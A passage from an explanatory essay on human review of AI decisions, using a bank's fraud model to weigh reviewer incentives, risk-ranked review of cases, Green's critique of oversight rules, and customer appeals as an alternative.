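The evidence that bonuses work is mixed. Beck and colleagues found that paying people for performance had no consistent effect. However, the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) offers some evidence that incentives matter. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, whereas studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found weak bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI properly, but experts also know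 more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of incentives. A bonus in a contract may also work differently from one in an experiment, because a contractor can improve training or allow more time, which an online worker can't do.

The bank's software should assign who reviews each case and who checks it afterwards, so that the contractor can't steer suspected tests to its best people. Random assignment was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. The EDPS also describes proposals by the researcher Laux to limit or rotate the terms of people in oversight roles so that they don't grow too close to the organisation they check.

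Laux also wants organisations to publish the results when they test their human oversight. It wouldn't be enough to publish only an agreement rate, like the 95 per cent of cases in which an outside audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The bank would have to publish its override, catch and false override rates together, with the number of test cases and who chose them. A public target would tempt the bank to use easy tests, so an outside auditor should choose the cases.

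### Spending 100 hours

Suppose the bank has 100 reviewer-hours for 10,000 cases, and the AI is wrong in 200 of them. If reviewers look at every case, they have 36 seconds for each. At that speed they might catch 15 per cent of the errors, or 30. If they look only at the 2,000 riskiest cases, they have 180 seconds for each. Suppose those cases contain 120 of the errors and reviewers catch 70 per cent of them. They then catch 84 errors, nearly three times as many, but they miss all 80 errors in the cases they don't review.

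The advantage depends on how well the bank can rank its cases by risk, and on whether the extra time helps.

| What reviewers look at | Errors in those cases | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cases, 36 seconds each | 200 | 15% | 30 | 170 |
| 2,000 cases, good ranking | 120 | 70% | 84 | 116 |
| 2,000 cases, ranking no better than chance | 40 | 70% | 28 | 172 |
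| 2,000 cases, misleading ranking | 20 | 70% | 14 | 186 |
| 2,000 cases, good ranking, but the screen lacks key evidence | 120 | 20% | 24 | 176 |

With a 70 per cent catch rate, concentrating on 2,000 cases is better as long as they contain at least 43 errors. A random 2,000 would contain about 40, so the ranking needs to be only slightly better than chance. But if the bank ranks cases by the model's confidence, and the model has high confidence in its wrong recommendations about tradespeople, those cases will be among the 8,000 that nobody opens.

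The good ranking in the table is plausible. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the 15 per cent of sentences with the lowest AI confidence contained 47 per cent of the AI's errors, about three times their share. The example assumes a similar ratio, with 20 per cent of the cases containing 60 per cent of the errors. But checking facts in sentences is a different task from spotting fraud, so the bank would have to measure how well its own ranking works.

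Reviewing fewer cases also reduces false overrides. If reviewers wrongly reject 0.5 per cent of the correct recommendations they see, reviewing everything adds 49 errors and removes 30, so the bank would have been better off with no review. Reviewing only the riskiest 2,000 cases adds about nine errors and removes 84.

The bank should still spend some of its time on the cases it considers safe, because otherwise it will never find out if its ranking is bad. It could use ten of the 100 hours to review 200 random low-risk cases for three minutes each. In one batch, reviewers would find one or two errors if the ranking were good and about three if it were worthless, which is too small a difference to judge by. After ten batches, the totals would be about 14 and 28, which are much easier to tell apart.

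The thousands of customers whose cases nobody opened would have received solely automated decisions. The bank couldn't honestly tell them that a person had checked, and the law may entitle them to safeguards.

### Green's case against oversight rules

These remedies assume that the bank should be using the model. Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can help keep a bad tool in use. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guides and other documents on the oversight of government algorithms, and found that they rarely cited evidence that oversight works. He reads most research as suggesting that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. The policies still reassure the public, so officials can adopt a flawed algorithm and blame the human reviewer when it fails.

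One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The court let judges consider the score when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and the score didn't determine the sentence. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and the court has no reason to allow a score that can't change any.

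Another example is the arrest of a Black man in Detroit after face recognition software misidentified him. The city's police chief blamed the investigators, although he had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a tool should answer for it. He adds that a perfect reviewer still wouldn't remove objections to a tool that expands surveillance or violates people's rights. Good review might even protect the tool from criticism.

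Green would make government agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would first rule out unacceptable uses, then ask how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm that had passed rigorous tests could make most decisions that need little judgement. People would decide alone when a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. They would also decide alone in the remaining situations, unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The agency would run these experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the tool, publish the results and wait for public approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get city council approval before using surveillance technology.

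This would stop agencies from assuming that a reviewer will catch whatever goes wrong. But passing an experiment is limited evidence of how reviewers will perform on the job, since the radiologists described earlier missed far more cancers in their ordinary work than in the laboratory. An agency would also need to test reviewers with seeded errors after adoption, and Green does want monitoring to continue. His examples show officials defending a tool by pointing to human oversight, but they don't show that the officials would otherwise have given it up.

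The case for keeping individual review is that a tool can win prior approval on its overall results and still make mistakes that harm particular people. A model that is right 98 per cent of the time might well pass Green's tests and still be wrong about 200 of 10,000 customers. Even hurried reviewers might help 30 of them. A reviewer can also act on facts that nobody thought to give the model, as child welfare staff in Allegheny County have done in their ordinary work.

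Green and the defenders of individual review differ mainly about what to do while nobody knows whether the review works. Green doesn't want algorithms to run without reviewers. If an agency hasn't yet adopted a tool, it can reasonably wait for proof that review works, because the old procedure continues in the meantime. If the agency already uses the tool to decide cases, removing weak review could make things worse unless the agency also stops using the tool. The agency should at least measure whether its reviewers catch more errors than they add.

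### Automating openly and strengthening appeals

A client whose reviewers add nothing could admit that its software decides, and spend the review budget on appeals instead. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models mathematically when this makes sense. People often treat the AI's opinion as new evidence even when it rests on facts they have already considered, so they count those facts twice. The model implies that, when this happens, a sufficiently capable AI will do better alone than with a person's help. The more information the two share, the less capable the AI has to be for this to hold. If people combined the information perfectly, their help would always improve the result.

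The reviewer in Manila sees little that the fraud model hasn't already used. The plumber has an invoice that wasn't available to the reviewer or the model, so an appeal adds more new information than a second review of mostly the same data.

But appeals help only the people who make them. Suppose the bank spends its 100 hours on appeals instead, and its staff reverse 90 per cent of the wrong decisions that customers contest. At least 94 of the 200 wronged customers would have to appeal for the bank to correct as many errors as in the earlier example, where it corrected 84. Green objects that a right to human intervention after the fact burdens people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. The bank could reduce this burden by telling every customer immediately that software had blocked the payment, accepting documents by phone and promising an answer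 within an hour.

The bank would also have to decide which actions the software may take alone. Ghanem suggests that an accountable person set limits in advance, that software act without approval within those limits, and that people audit a sample of its actions afterwards. The most important condition is that somebody can quickly undo the action. A one-hour hold on a payment might qualify if the bank releases the money automatically when the hour is up. Closing the plumber's account wouldn't qualify, because the plumber would still have lost the bathroom job even if the bank reopened the account a month later.
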